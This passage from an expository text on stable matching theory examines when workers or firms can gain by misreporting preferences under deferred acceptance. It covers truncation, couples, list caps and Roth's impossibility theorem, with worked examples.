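| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f1, f2, f3 | f3 | accepts anyone |

If everyone reports truthfully, w1 and w3 both propose to f1, which keeps w3, while w2 proposes to f2. Worker w1 then proposes to f2 and displaces w2, who proposes to f1 and displaces w3. Worker w3 proposes to f2, is rejected, and ends up at f3. The result matches w1 with f2 and w2 with f1, although each would rather have the other's job.

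Suppose w3 lists f3 first instead. Each worker then proposes to a different firm, and the procedure stops after one round. Workers w1 and w2 get their first choices, and w3 still gets f3, the only firm on her menu. Her truthful proposal to f1 could not get her the job, but it started the chain of rejections that kept w1 and w2 from getting their first choices.

Eleven of w3's sixteen possible lists get her f3, so she has no selfish reason to prefer one of them to another. Four of the eleven, including her true list, put f1 above f3 and start the chain, while the other seven avoid it.

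The new matching is stable for the submitted lists but not for the true ones. Worker w3 prefers f1 to f3, and f1 prefers her to w1, so they are a blocking pair that does not show up under her false list. The group proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that worker v is honest, and here v is w3.

The example also shows why the firms have to propose in the trial run that determines a menu. If the workers proposed in a trial run without w3, f1 would wrongly appear on w3's menu, because it would end up with w1 and it prefers w3 to w1. But if w3 took the job from w1, w1 would displace w2 at f2, and w2 would then take f1 from w3.

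Weak group strategy-proofness rules out joint lies in which every liar gains. Strong group strategy-proofness also rules out joint lies in which at least one liar gains and none loses. Worker-proposing deferred acceptance has only the weak property. *A Weakly Group Strategy-Proof and Pareto-Stable Matching Mechanism with Two-Sided Indifferences* (Kawase and Sato, 2026) notes that no stable mechanism can have the strong property, even when each firm hires one worker and all rankings are strict.

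### How useful is this kind of cheating?

Chien-Chung Huang (2005), in *How Hard is it to Cheat in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm?*, studied which joint lies could work if the workers knew everyone's preferences. Most changes to a list are useless. Huang shows that the matching stays the same if workers only rearrange the firms above their honest match, or only those below it. Moving firms from above their honest match to below it never makes any worker worse off, and it sometimes makes other workers better off.

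In *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm*, Huang proves that every joint lie that helps some worker and harms no liar has the same structure. Some workers form a ring in which each prefers the next one's firm to her own, but accomplices would prevent the exchange if they proposed to those firms. The accomplices move the firms down their lists, and the workers in the ring exchange jobs. In the second example, w1 and w2 form the ring and w3 is the accomplice. In one of Huang's examples with five workers, two accomplices keep the jobs they would have had anyway, while two other workers move from their third choices to their first.

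Accomplices cannot all be rewarded by taking turns, with each helping in one scheme and benefiting from another. Huang proves that every scheme of this kind needs at least one accomplice who can never belong to a ring. In the five-worker example, one of the two accomplices could benefit from a different ring, but the other has nothing to offer in an exchange because nobody else prefers her firm to their own. No lottery over the schemes gives every liar a chance of a better job without exposing any of them to the risk of a worse one.

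If they accept some risk, all the liars can gain on average. In the second example, suppose w2 and w3 agree to draw lots to decide which of them will put f3 first while the other is honest. The possible results are:

| Worker | Everyone honest | w3 puts f3 first | w2 puts f3 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2 (second choice) | f1 (first choice) | f2 (second choice) |
| w2 | f1 (second choice) | f2 (first choice) | f3 (third choice) |
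| w3 | f3 (third choice) | f3 (third choice) | f1 (first choice) |

If w3 lies with probability 3/4 and w2 with probability 1/4, w2's average rank improves from 2 to 1.5 and w3's from 3 to 2.5. This assumes that average rank fairly measures how much they like the result. A worker who would find their third choice disastrous would refuse, and Huang concedes that workers may not value ranks evenly.

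The agreement is also hard to enforce. When the lot falls on w2, she can break her promise by submitting her true list and get f1 instead of f3. When it falls on w3, she is no better or worse off for keeping her promise. So the scheme requires trust as well as detailed knowledge of the other participants' lists.

### The cost to workers

The second example also shows that the mechanism can produce a matching that is not *efficient for workers*, even when everyone is honest. A matching is efficient for workers if no other matching makes some worker better off without making any worker worse off. Here, w1 and w2 could gain by exchanging jobs, and w3 would be unaffected.

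The exchange would make both firms worse off, moving f1 from its first choice to its last and f2 from its first to its second. Every stable matching is efficient if we count the firms' interests too, as Manea notes in *Matching Theory* (2016). Suppose another matching made someone better off and nobody worse off. That person's new partner would also have changed partners and, since rankings are strict, would also be better off. The two would then have blocked the original matching.

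Roth proves that no matching, stable or not, gives every worker a firm she prefers to her result under worker-proposing deferred acceptance. He assumes equal numbers of workers and firms, all acceptable to one another. The procedure then ends when the last firm without a proposal, f3 in the second example, receives one. Every worker matched elsewhere prefers her own firm to that one, because she never reached it on her list. A matching that made every worker better off would still have to assign someone to that firm, and that worker would be no better off than before.

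### No other stable mechanism is strategy-proof for workers

Alcalde and Barberà proved in 1994 that worker-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism that is strategy-proof for workers. A stable mechanism that treated firms more generously would therefore not always give workers an incentive to be honest.

The rural hospitals theorem again gives a short proof, this time that some worker can gain by misreporting under any stable mechanism that sometimes chooses a matching other than the worker-optimal one. In some market, such a mechanism gives a worker w an outcome worse than f, her best stable partner. Suppose she cuts off her list just below f. The worker-optimal matching of the original market is still stable and gives her a job, so by the theorem every stable matching for the new lists gives her a job too. Only f and firms she prefers to it remain on her list, so the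 mechanism must match her with one of them, and she gains by truncating her list, as w1 did when the firms proposed in the first example.

The office can also give up stability and look for improvements after the procedure has finished. The economist Onur Kesten's *efficiency-adjusted* deferred acceptance does this, as *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent* (Chen and Möller, 2024) explains. It looks for workers like w3 in the second example, whom a firm holds while rejecting somebody else and later drops. If such a worker consents, the office deletes that firm from her list and runs the procedure again. Consenting never changes her own result. When the office deletes f1 from w3's list, w1 and w2 get their first choices.

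With this adjustment, the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof. Suppose that w1 in the second example would accept only f1, and the others' preferences are unchanged. If she reports truthfully, f1 rejects her in favor of w3 and she has no job. The office has nothing to adjust, because w2 and w3 both have their first choices. If she instead falsely adds f2 to the end of her list, she displaces w2 at f2, w2 displaces w3 at f1, and the office may delete w3's proposal to f1 if w3 has consented. The second run then gives w1 the job at f1. She has gained by claiming that she would accept a job she does not want, and w3 has lost her first choice.

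Chen and Möller report a general result by Alva and Manjunath that also rules out other adjustments. Any strategy-proof mechanism whose matchings are always at least as good for every worker as some stable matching must be worker-proposing deferred acceptance itself. Chen and Möller also prove a theorem that partly supports Kesten's version. They assume that a worker knows how the firms score her, but not other workers' scores, lists or consent decisions. Afterwards she sees the matching and the lowest score that each firm accepted. Under these conditions, an honest worker never discovers another list that would certainly have done at least as well and might have done better.

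A mechanism can be both efficient for workers and strategy-proof if it doesn't have to be stable. Under *top trading cycles*, which Gonczarowski and colleagues also describe, each worker points to her favourite remaining firm and each firm points to the remaining worker it ranks highest. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, each worker in it gets the firm she points to and leaves with it. In the second example, w1 points to f1, f1 to w2, w2 to f2, and f2 back to w1. So w1 gets f1, w2 gets f2, and w3 is left with f3. Both w1 and w2 get their first choices without anyone lying, but w3 can complain that f1 went to a worker it ranks below her.

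## When does the guarantee to workers fail?

The theorem that no worker gains from a false list applies when the workers propose, each can list every firm she would accept, and each wants one job and doesn't care who gets the others. It also requires that firms don't need particular combinations of workers and that their rankings don't depend on what the workers report. Real markets break all of these assumptions, and some workers can then gain by misreporting.

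### Short lists

Suppose the office in the first example lets each worker list only one firm. Worker w2 ranks f1, f3, f2, so if she is honest she lists f1. Firm f1 takes w3 instead, and w2 has no job. If she lists f3, she gets f3. But if w1 and w3 had both listed f2, w2 could have had her first choice by listing f1. Her best list depends on the other lists, so she has no dominant strategy.

Haeringer and Klijn (2008), in *Constrained School Choice*, study caps of any size on the number of firms a worker can list. A worker who would accept no more firms than the cap allows still does best to submit her true list. Any other worker has to decide which firms to leave out, and then she can't do better than to list the remaining firms in her true order. This follows from applying the ordinary theorem as if the remaining firms were the only ones she would accept.

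Caps can also lead to unstable matchings. In one of Haeringer and Klijn's examples, each worker may list two firms:

| Worker | True list | Submitted list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f3, f2 | f1, f3 | f1 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w2 | f3, f1, f2 | f1, f2 | f2 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f3, f2, f1 | f3, f1 | f3 | w1, w2, w3 |

The submitted lists match w1 with f1, w2 with f2 and w3 with f3. Worker w2 and firm f3 prefer each other to their matches, but w2 can't get f3 by listing it. If she lists f3, it drops w3, w3 takes f1 from w1, and w1 takes f3 from w2. No worker can gain by changing only her own list, so the lists are a Nash equilibrium. Worker w3 gets her first choice, whereas she would get her second if all three workers listed their top two firms.

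Haeringer and Klijn prove that if a set of lists is an equilibrium under one cap on list length, it is still an equilibrium when the cap is raised or removed. The cap is therefore not the only cause of the instability. But without a cap, no list serves a worker better than her true preferences, whatever the others do, and if every worker reports truthfully the matching is stable.

*Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) reports that more than 80% of centralised admissions systems for primary and secondary schools limit how many schools a student can rank. *When do Reforms meet fairness concerns in school admissions?* (2020) gives three to five schools as the typical limit. In Paris, according to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), students can rank up to eight public high schools, while a district usually offers between 10 and 17.

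New York City used to let high school applicants list at most 12 programmes. According to Haeringer and Klijn, more than 90,000 students a year chose among about 500 programmes, and about a quarter of them listed the full 12. *Longer Lists Yield Better Matchings* (Faenza and Vuorinen, 2025) reports that the city's education department advised applicants to keep some places for "safe schools", where they had high priority. This was sound advice under a cap, but deferred acceptance is supposed to make such strategy unnecessary. In September 2024 the city announced that applicants could list as many schools as they wanted (Chalkbeat, 2024).

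Faenza and Vuorinen estimate how short lists affect workers' chances of getting a job in a simple model. All firms rank the workers in the same order, so the procedure is equivalent to workers choosing in that order. There are n firms with one position each, and every worker lists d firms at random. In a large market, the worker who chooses nth gets a job with a probability between 33% and 40% if d is 1, and between 48% and 49% if d is 12. Longer lists also improve the chances of everyone ahead of her. They can hurt workers much further back, because the workers ahead of them fill more positions. Workers beyond about place 1.22n are more likely to get a job when everyone lists one firm than when everyone lists two.

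### When the firms propose

When the firms propose in the first example, w1 can get f2 instead of f1 by listing only f2, because w3 then gives up f2 for f1. This lie is risky unless w1 knows the other lists. If w3 prefers f2 to f1, w3 keeps f2, and w1 has no job because she has refused f1 and f3. Suppose the jobs at f2, f1 and f3 are worth 10, 8 and 1 to w1, and having no job is worth 0. Telling the truth gets her 8 whichever firm w3 prefers. Listing only f2 gets her 10 if w3 prefers f1 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average only if she is more than 80% sure that w3 prefers f1. Listing f2, f3, f1 is less risky, because she still gets f3 if she is wrong about w3. This lie is better on average than the truth if she is more than about 78% sure.

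A worker may not know which side proposes. Sun and He (2026), in *Truth-Telling and Information Design in School Choice Problems*, model students who are unsure whether students or schools propose. Students with certain beliefs and preferences may misreport their preferences even when students propose.

A worker cannot always tell from the result whether the office ran the version it promised. Suppose the office promises the worker-proposing version but runs the firm-proposing one in the first example. Worker w1 sees that she has f1, w2 has f3 and w3 has f2. She would have seen the same matching if the workers had proposed and w3 had listed f2 first. As far as a worker can tell, any stable matching could have come from the worker-proposing version, because the other workers might each have listed only the firm they got.

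Sirguiado and Xie prove a more limited guarantee. If every worker sees the whole matching, the office cannot secretly depart from worker-proposing deferred acceptance in a way that benefits any worker, because at least one worker will be able to tell that the promised procedure could not have produced that matching. This result does not cover a switch to the firm-proposing version, which benefits no worker.

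### Couples

In the second example, w3 can give w1 and w2 their first choices by listing f3 first, without getting a worse job herself. If w3 is married to w1 and cares which job w1 gets, she has a reason to lie.

Couples can also make lying worthwhile for single workers. In the usual model, which *Matching with Couples Revisited* (2010) sets out, each couple submits one list that ranks pairs of jobs. A couple and two firms can then block a matching together. Take a market in which w3 and w4 are a couple:

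| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2 | f1 | w2, w1, w4 |
| w2 | f3, f1 | f2 | w4, w1 |
| w3 and w4 | w3 at f4 and w4 at f1; then w3 at f3 and w4 at f2 | f3 | w3, w2 |
| | | f4 | w3 |

Suppose everyone is honest and the couple proposes to two firms at a time. Firm f1 rejects w4 because it prefers w1. Her husband w3 then gives up f4, and the couple moves on to f3 and f2, which pushes w2 out of f3. Worker w2 proposes to f1, which drops w1 for her. Worker w1 then proposes to f2, but f2 prefers w4, so w1 ends up without a job. The resulting matching is the only stable one.

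If w1 ranks f2 first instead, every proposal in the first round goes to a different firm, so she gets f2 and everyone else gets their first choice. Proposing honestly to f1 made her lose both f1 and f2. If w3 and w4 had been single and each willing to take either of their two jobs separately, w3 would have stayed at f4 and w4 would have moved to f2 alone, so w1 would have kept f1.

The proof that honesty is best fails here because it relies on the rural hospitals theorem, which does not hold in this market. If w1 lists only f2, one stable matching gives her that job, while another leaves her unemployed and places the couple at f3 and f2, and w2 at f1. *Exploring Strategy-Proofness, Uniqueness, and Pareto Optimality for the Stable Matching Problem with Couples* (2015) also presents a market with couples where a single worker gains by reordering her list even though there is only one stable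 matching. It proves that truncating her list would not help her if one of the stable matchings is best for all the workers.

When some workers apply as couples, there may be no stable matching. Suppose w1 is single and prefers f1 to f2. A couple, w2 and w3, will accept jobs only if w2 works at f1 and w3 works at f2. Firm f1 prefers w2 to w1, and f2 prefers w1 to w3. No matching is stable under these preferences.

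- If the couple has both jobs, w1 and f2 block the matching.
- If w1 is at f2, she and f1 block it, because f1 is empty.
- If w1 is at f1, the couple and both firms block it.
- If nobody has a job, any of them can block it.

*Characterizing Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Non-Responsive Couples* (2025) credits Roth with first noticing this problem and Klaus and Klijn with a condition that removes it. The condition is that a couple is always better off when one partner gets a job he or she prefers and the other's job stays the same. Couples who want to live in the same city often violate it, since a better job far away may be worse for them than an ordinary one nearby.

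### Workers with more than one job

A worker who can hold several jobs may compete against herself. Suppose w1 wants two part-time jobs and ranks the firms f1, f2, f3. Worker w2 wants one job and ranks them f2, f1, f3. Firm f1 prefers w2, while f2 and f3 prefer w1.

If w1 reports her preferences truthfully, she proposes to f1 and f2. Firm f2 rejects w2 in her favor, w2 then proposes to f1 and takes that job from w1, and w1 ends up with f2 and f3. If she instead moves f2 to the end of her list, she proposes to f1 and f3 first. Worker w2 gets f2 and never proposes to f1, so w1 keeps f1 and f3, which she prefers to f2 and f3. Roth describes a similar lie by a firm with two positions when the firms propose.

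Worker w1 can use this lie safely only if she knows something about w2, because if w2 has left the market, she gets f1 and f2 by being honest but f1 and f3 by lying. Economists therefore distinguish such lies from *obvious manipulations*, which require no such knowledge. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty. The lie by w1 meets neither condition. Her worst result is f2 and f3 either way, and her best result from honesty, f1 and f2, is better than anything she can get by lying.

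Arribillaga, Millan and Pepa Risma (2026), in *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching*, prove that no lie by a worker is an obvious manipulation of worker-proposing deferred acceptance, as long as no worker would ever take two contracts with the same firm and neither side needs particular contracts in combination. Workers can still gain by lying in some markets.

The result changes if a worker is willing to hold two contracts with one firm. In one example, retold here with day and night contracts, the firm wants to sign only one contract. It prefers w1 on days, then w1 on nights, then w2. Worker w1 would happily do both, but she prefers nights to days. If she reports this truthfully, the firm takes her for days and refuses the night contract. If she says she will accept only nights, she gets nights whatever w2 reports, so both her best and her worst possible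 outcomes improve.

Switching to another stable mechanism would not help. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that every stable mechanism allows obvious manipulations if some firm would accept either of two contracts with a worker if it were the only one she offered, but picks one of them when she offers both.

### Firms that need a combination of workers

Firms that hire several people may care about which combination of workers they get. If the firms' choices satisfy two conditions, workers who each want one job still cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

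The first condition is *substitutability*. When more workers apply to a firm, it must still reject everyone it would have rejected before. A firm that needs a pair of workers violates this, because it rejects either of them alone but hires both if they apply together.

Suppose f1 will hire w1 and w2 together or nobody. Worker w1 will accept only f1 and f2, in that order, w2 will accept only f3 and f1, in that order, and w3 will accept only f3. Firms f2 and f3 have one position each and accept anyone, and f3 ranks w3 first. If all the workers report truthfully, f1 rejects w1 in the first round because she is its only applicant, and f3 rejects w2 in favor of w3. In the next round, w1 goes to f2, and f1 rejects w2 because she is now its only applicant. If w1 instead lists f3 ahead of f1, f3 rejects both her and w2 in the first round. They then apply to f1 at the same time, and it hires both.

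The matching under truthful reports was also unstable, because f1, w1 and w2 would all have preferred to be matched together. Letting f1 reconsider old applications would not fully solve the problem, because f2 may already be holding w1 by the time w2 applies. When firms' preferences are substitutable, a firm never wants to take back a worker it has rejected, so the final matching is stable.

Honesty also requires the *law of aggregate demand*, which says that a firm never hires fewer workers when more apply. A firm with a fixed salary budget can break this law by hiring one expensive worker instead of two cheaper ones. Suppose f1 hires w3 alone if she applies, and otherwise takes w1, w2 or both. Firm f2 has one position:

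| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2, f1 | f1 | w3 alone; otherwise w1 and w2, or either of them |
| w2 | f1, f2 | f2 | w2, w1, w3 |
| w3 | f2, f1 | | |

Firm f1's preferences satisfy substitutability, because an application from w3 only leads f1 to reject more workers. If everyone reports truthfully, f2 holds w1 and rejects w3, who then applies to f1. Firm f1 drops w2 to hire w3, and w2 applies to f2, which drops w1 to hire w2. Worker w1 then applies to f1, which wants only w3, so w1 ends up without a job. If w1 instead lists f1 first, she gets a job there alongside w2, and f2 hires w3.

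If f1 had had two positions to fill, it would have kept both w2 and w3, and w1 would have kept f2. Substitutability and the law of aggregate demand together restore the rural hospitals theorem, and so the proof that workers do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. Hatfield and Milgrom showed in 2005 that worker-proposing deferred acceptance is stable and strategy-proof for workers if every firm satisfies both conditions.

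The two conditions are stricter than necessary when workers and firms can choose among several kinds of contract. Hatfield, Kominers and Westkamp (2015) point out in *Stability, Strategy-Proofness, and Cumulative Offer Mechanisms* that the conditions need to hold only for the sequences of proposals that a firm could actually receive from workers.

But even if both conditions hold along all such sequences, a worker may gain by lying. One of their examples, given here with concrete contract terms, has a single firm and two workers. Worker w1 prefers a high wage but would accept a low one. Worker w2 prefers to work part-time but would accept full-time. The firm ranks its options from best to worst as follows: w2 alone, full-time; w1 at the low wage with w2 part-time; w1 alone at the low wage; w1 alone at the high wage; and w2 alone, part-time.

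If w1 reports truthfully, she asks for the high wage. The firm prefers hiring her at that wage to hiring w2 part-time, so it rejects w2's first proposal, which is to work part-time. Worker w2 then offers to work full-time, and the firm drops w1 and hires only w2. If w1 asks only for the low wage, the firm hires both workers, and w2 never offers to work full-time.

Hatfield and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that no worker could gain by lying if the firm were the only one in the market. They prove that the three conditions together are enough to guarantee that some stable mechanism is strategy-proof for workers. The conditions are also necessary in the sense that if a firm violates any of them, some markets with that firm have no such mechanism.

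### Firms that rank workers by what they report

Some schools give priority to applicants who rank them first, a rule known as *first preference first*. If firms do the same, a worker's list affects how they rank her as well as where she applies. In the earlier market where immediate acceptance went wrong, w1 ranks f1, f2, f3. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, w1 still gets f2 after f1 rejects her. If f2 follows this rule, it keeps w3, who listed it first, and w1 ends up at f3. She can get f2 by listing it first, the same lie that worked under immediate acceptance.

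Workers may also report facts about themselves that firms cannot check before hiring. Dimitrov and Majumdar (2025), in *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes*, study a market in which everyone ranks f1 first, f2 second and f3 last, and every firm wants the most able worker it can get. Only the worker knows her own ability, so the office asks her to report it. The office matches the worker who reports the highest ability with f1, the next with f2 and the third with f3. Deferred acceptance would give the same matching from the same reports, whichever side proposed. A worker can therefore report truthfully which firms she prefers and still lie about her ability.

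Suppose w1, w2 and w3 have abilities of 9, 7 and 4, and w2 claims to have 10. She gets f1, and w1 drops to f2. Once w2 starts work, f1 learns that her ability is 7. But f1 otherwise knows only who works where, so as far as it knows, 7 could be the highest ability in the market. It therefore has no clear reason to replace her, and w2 has gained by lying.

Dimitrov and Majumdar's remedy is for the office to announce all the reports. Firm f1 then sees that w2 claimed 10 and knows that she lied. Workers have no reason to understate their ability, so w3, who reported 4, must be worse than w2. Worker w1, who reported 9, could be better or worse than w2. The model also assumes that a firm that catches its worker lying concludes that some other worker is better than she is, and here that can only be w1. Firm f1 therefore wants to replace w2 with w1, who prefers f1 to f2, so the lie fails.

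With this assumption, Dimitrov and Majumdar prove that no worker can gain by misreporting her ability when the others are honest. The office only has to tell each firm the reports that are lower than its own worker's. The guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness because it assumes that the others are honest. It also depends on firms being able to replace a worker after she has started. If firms also have private information about their own quality, even announcing all the workers' reports no longer ensures that honesty is best.

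## How can a firm gain by misreporting its list?

Worker-proposing deferred acceptance guarantees that truthful reporting is optimal for workers, but not for firms. A firm can sometimes get a worker it prefers by rejecting an acceptable one, because the rejected worker may then displace someone the first firm likes better from a position at another firm. In the markets below, each firm has one position.

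### Two lies in the first example

Here is the first example again:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2, f1, f3 | f1 | w1, w3, w2 |
| w2 | f1, f3, f2 | f2 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f1, f2, f3 | f3 | w1, w3, w2 |

If everyone reports truthfully, w1 goes to f2, w2 to f3 and w3 to f1. Firm f1 prefers w1 to w3 and can get her by submitting either of two false lists. One is a *truncation*, which keeps the true order but drops workers from the end. Here f1 lists only w1. The other keeps all three workers but swaps the last two, so f1 submits w1, w2, w3.

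| Round | f1 lists only w1 | f1 lists w1, w2, w3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 rejects w2 and w3; f2 holds w1 | f1 holds w2 and rejects w3; f2 holds w1 |
| 2 | w2 proposes to f3, which holds her; w3 proposes to f2, which drops w1 | w3 proposes to f2, which drops w1 |
| 3 | w1 proposes to f1, which holds her | w1 proposes to f1, which drops w2 |
| 4 | | w2 proposes to f3, which holds her |

Both lies work because f1 turns w3 away, which starts the chain of rejections that leads to the firm-optimal stable matching.

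If f1 is wrong about w3's second choice, both misreports leave it worse off than an honest list would. Suppose w3 ranks f3 second instead of f2, so she never displaces w1. Then f1's position stays empty if it listed only w1, and f1 gets w2, its last choice, if it submitted the reordered list. An honest list would have matched it with w3.

### Roth's impossibility theorem

No other stable mechanism would remove the problem. Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy for every participant. A market with two workers and two firms is enough to prove it:

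| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2 | f1 | w2, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f1 | f2 | w1, w2 |

In this small market from Gale and Shapley, one stable matching gives both workers their first choice and the other gives both firms theirs. A stable mechanism has to pick one of these two matchings.

Suppose the mechanism picks the workers' favourite stable matching, which matches f1 with w1. Firm f1 can then submit a list with only its first choice, w2, on it. The firms' favourite matching, which matches f1 with w2, is still stable for the new lists. By the rural hospitals theorem, every stable matching for these lists therefore gives f1 a worker. That worker can only be w2, so the mechanism has to match f1 with w2.

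Now suppose the mechanism picks the matching the firms prefer, so that w1 gets f2. By the same argument, w1 can get f1 by listing only f1. So whichever matching the mechanism picks, somebody can gain by truncating their list.

Choosing between the two matchings at random doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either. If the matching the workers prefer has any chance of being chosen, f1 can remove that chance by listing only w2.

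Mandal uses the same small market and extends the result to any market with at least two participants on each side by assuming that the extra participants find nobody acceptable.

If each firm has one position, the office can still decide which side has a reason to lie. When the firms propose, the proof for workers applies to firms instead, and honesty is a dominant strategy for them. Roth (1985) showed in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* that no stable mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy for firms with several positions.

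Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Machiavellian frontier of stable mechanisms* that no stable mechanism can meet even a certain requirement weaker than strategy-proofness. The requirement is that a participant's match stays the same if the participant leaves the top of its list alone and changes the rest only by moving the match it gets from truthful reporting higher, rearranging everyone below that match, or both. This seems mild, because the participant already prefers its match to everyone below it.

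The first example shows how worker-proposing deferred acceptance can fail to give firms an incentive to report truthfully. Suppose f1's true list is w1, w2, w3. If f1 reports this list, it gets w1. If it swaps w2 and w3, it gets w3 instead, because it no longer rejects w3, so w3 never proposes to f2.

### When there is something to gain

A firm that reports honestly gets its worst stable partner. If everyone else reports honestly, lying can get the firm a partner no better than its best stable one.

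To prove this, suppose that some false list gets firm f a worker x whom it finds acceptable. The first two steps of the proof that workers cannot gain also work for firms. They show that if f submits its true list cut off just below x, every stable matching for the new lists gives it x or a worker it prefers to x.

Any such matching is also stable for the true lists. Restoring the rest of f's list could create a blocking pair only between f and a worker it had cut off, but f prefers its current worker to all of those. So f has a stable partner it likes at least as much as x, which means no lie can get f a worker it prefers to its best stable partner.

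The proof also shows that some truncation always does at least as well as any other lie, a result that Chen and colleagues trace to Roth and Vande Vate. In particular, f gets its best stable partner by cutting its list just below her.

A firm can therefore gain exactly when it has at least two stable partners. If a market has two or more stable matchings, some firm gets different workers in them and can gain by lying. David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor proved this in 1985, according to *Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm* (Gonczarowski and Friedgut, 2013). If there is only one stable matching, nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. A later section covers how often firms have several stable partners.

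### How far to truncate

A firm has to decide where to cut its list. Gale and Shapley's market with three stable matchings shows what each cut does:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f3, f1 | f2 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f3, f1, f2 | f3 | w1, w2, w3 |

All three workers are stable partners of f1. Suppose the others are honest:

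| List f1 submits | Proposals in the whole run | Worker f1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| w2, w3, w1 (the truth) | 3 | w1 (third choice) |
| w2, w3 | 6 | w3 (second choice) |
| w2 | 9 | w2 (first choice) |

When f1 rejects w1, w1 displaces w2 at f2, w2 displaces w3 at f3, and w3 proposes to f1. If f1 also rejects w3, another chain of rejections leads w2 to propose to f1.

In general, a firm that truncates its list gets the worst stable partner still on it. Nothing changes if the firm cuts only workers it ranks below the match it would get by reporting truthfully. If it also cuts its best stable partner, its position stays empty, because any worker it got would be a stable partner it prefers to its best one, which is impossible. In the first example, f3's only stable partner is w2, whom it ranks last, so if f3 cuts her in the hope of someone better, it gets nobody.

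A firm could find where to cut its list without knowing anyone else's preferences if it could watch a trial run. Teo, Sethuraman and Tan (1999), in *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited*, prove that a firm that rejects every proposal will receive one from its best stable partner and none from anyone it likes better. If x is the best worker to propose, a list cut off just below x would have matched the firm with her, so she is a stable partner. The best stable partner must propose, because a list cut off just below her would match the firm with her. In a clearinghouse, however, the firm submits one list and doesn't see the proposals, so it would need to know the other lists to work out which proposals it would receive.

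### When firms must rank everyone

Some markets don't allow truncation. Teo and colleagues studied the placement of pupils in Singapore's secondary schools, where neither side could declare anyone unacceptable. A firm in such a market can misreport only by reordering its list.

In the two-by-two market, a firm can't change the match by reordering its list. The workers propose to different firms, each firm has to hold its only applicant, and the procedure stops after one round. The same happens in any market where every worker ranks a different firm first. Even if all the firms in Gale and Shapley's three-by-three market reordered their lists together, each would still get the worker it truly ranks last.

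With two workers, two firms and complete lists, worker-proposing deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for everyone. If both workers propose to the same firm, that firm keeps the one it prefers and the other firm gets the remaining worker. Neither firm can do better by lying. Chen and colleagues cite Sirguiado and Torres-Martínez's result that, in markets where staying unmatched is not an option, Roth's theorem holds if and only if each side has at least three participants.

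The first example proves the theorem for three workers and three firms. It has two stable matchings. If a mechanism picks the worker-optimal one, f1 can submit the list w1, w2, w3, which makes the firm-optimal matching the only stable one. If it picks the firm-optimal one, w1 can submit the list f2, f3, f1, which makes the worker-optimal matching the only stable one.

Reordering can also help a firm without getting it all the way to its best stable partner. Teo and colleagues give this market:

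| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2, f3, f4, f5, f1 | f1 | w1, w2, w3, w5, w4 |
| w2 | f3, f4, f5, f1, f2 | f2 | w2, w1, w4, w5, w3 |
| w3 | f5, f1, f4, f2, f3 | f3 | w3, w2, w5, w1, w4 |
| w4 | f3, f1, f2, f4, f5 | f4 | w4, w5, w1, w2, w3 |
| w5 | f1, f5, f2, f3, f4 | f5 | w5, w1, w2, w3, w4 |

If everyone reports truthfully, f1 receives proposals from w5 and w4 and keeps w5, its fourth choice, over w4, its last. But f1 does best if it reports w3 first and w4 second. It then keeps w4 and rejects w5, who proposes to f5. To hire her, f5 drops w3, who then proposes to f1, and f1 drops w4 to hire w3.

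| List f1 submits | Workers who propose to f1 | Worker f1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3, w5, w4 (the truth) | w5, w4 | w5 |
| w4, w1, w2, w3, w5 | w5, w4, w3 | w4 |
| w3, w4, w1, w2, w5 | w5, w4, w3 | w3 |

In Teo and colleagues' method for finding the best reordering, the firm takes each worker who proposes to it, moves that worker to the top of its list, runs the procedure again and notes any new proposers. It does the same with the new proposers until no more appear. With n workers, this takes at most n runs. The firm can get any worker found this way, and no reordering gets it anyone better than the best of them.

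Here the search ends with w3. The five firms all rank different workers first, so the firm-optimal matching gives each its first choice. If f1 could truncate its list, it would therefore list only w1 and get her. Every firm except f4, which already has its first choice, could gain by being the only one to lie if truncation were possible, but only f1 can gain this way by reordering.

Teo and colleagues also tested the method on 1,000 random markets with eight workers and eight firms. In 740 of them, no firm could gain by reordering its list without removing anyone. Requiring firms to rank everyone therefore removes much of the incentive to lie, but it also forces them to accept workers they may not want.

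### Why one firm's gain doesn't hurt other firms

When f1 lies successfully in the first example, f2 also moves from its second choice to its first, and f3 keeps w2. Workers w1 and w3 both drop from their first choice to their second.

If a firm truncates its list just below its best stable partner, the result is stable for the true lists. Truthful reporting produces the worst stable matching for every firm, so the truncation cannot hurt any other firm. A different lie, or several lies at once, may produce a matching that is not stable for the true lists, and then this argument does not apply. Gonczarowski and Friedgut proved more generally that if any group of firms lies and no liar ends up worse off, then no other firm is worse off and no worker is better off.

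The proof works backward from one rejection to an earlier one until none are left. Suppose the lies make some worker u better off by moving her to firm g. She prefers g to her honest match, so in the honest run she must have proposed to g before reaching that match, and g rejected her for some worker v it liked better. The lies therefore make g worse off, so g is not one of the liars.

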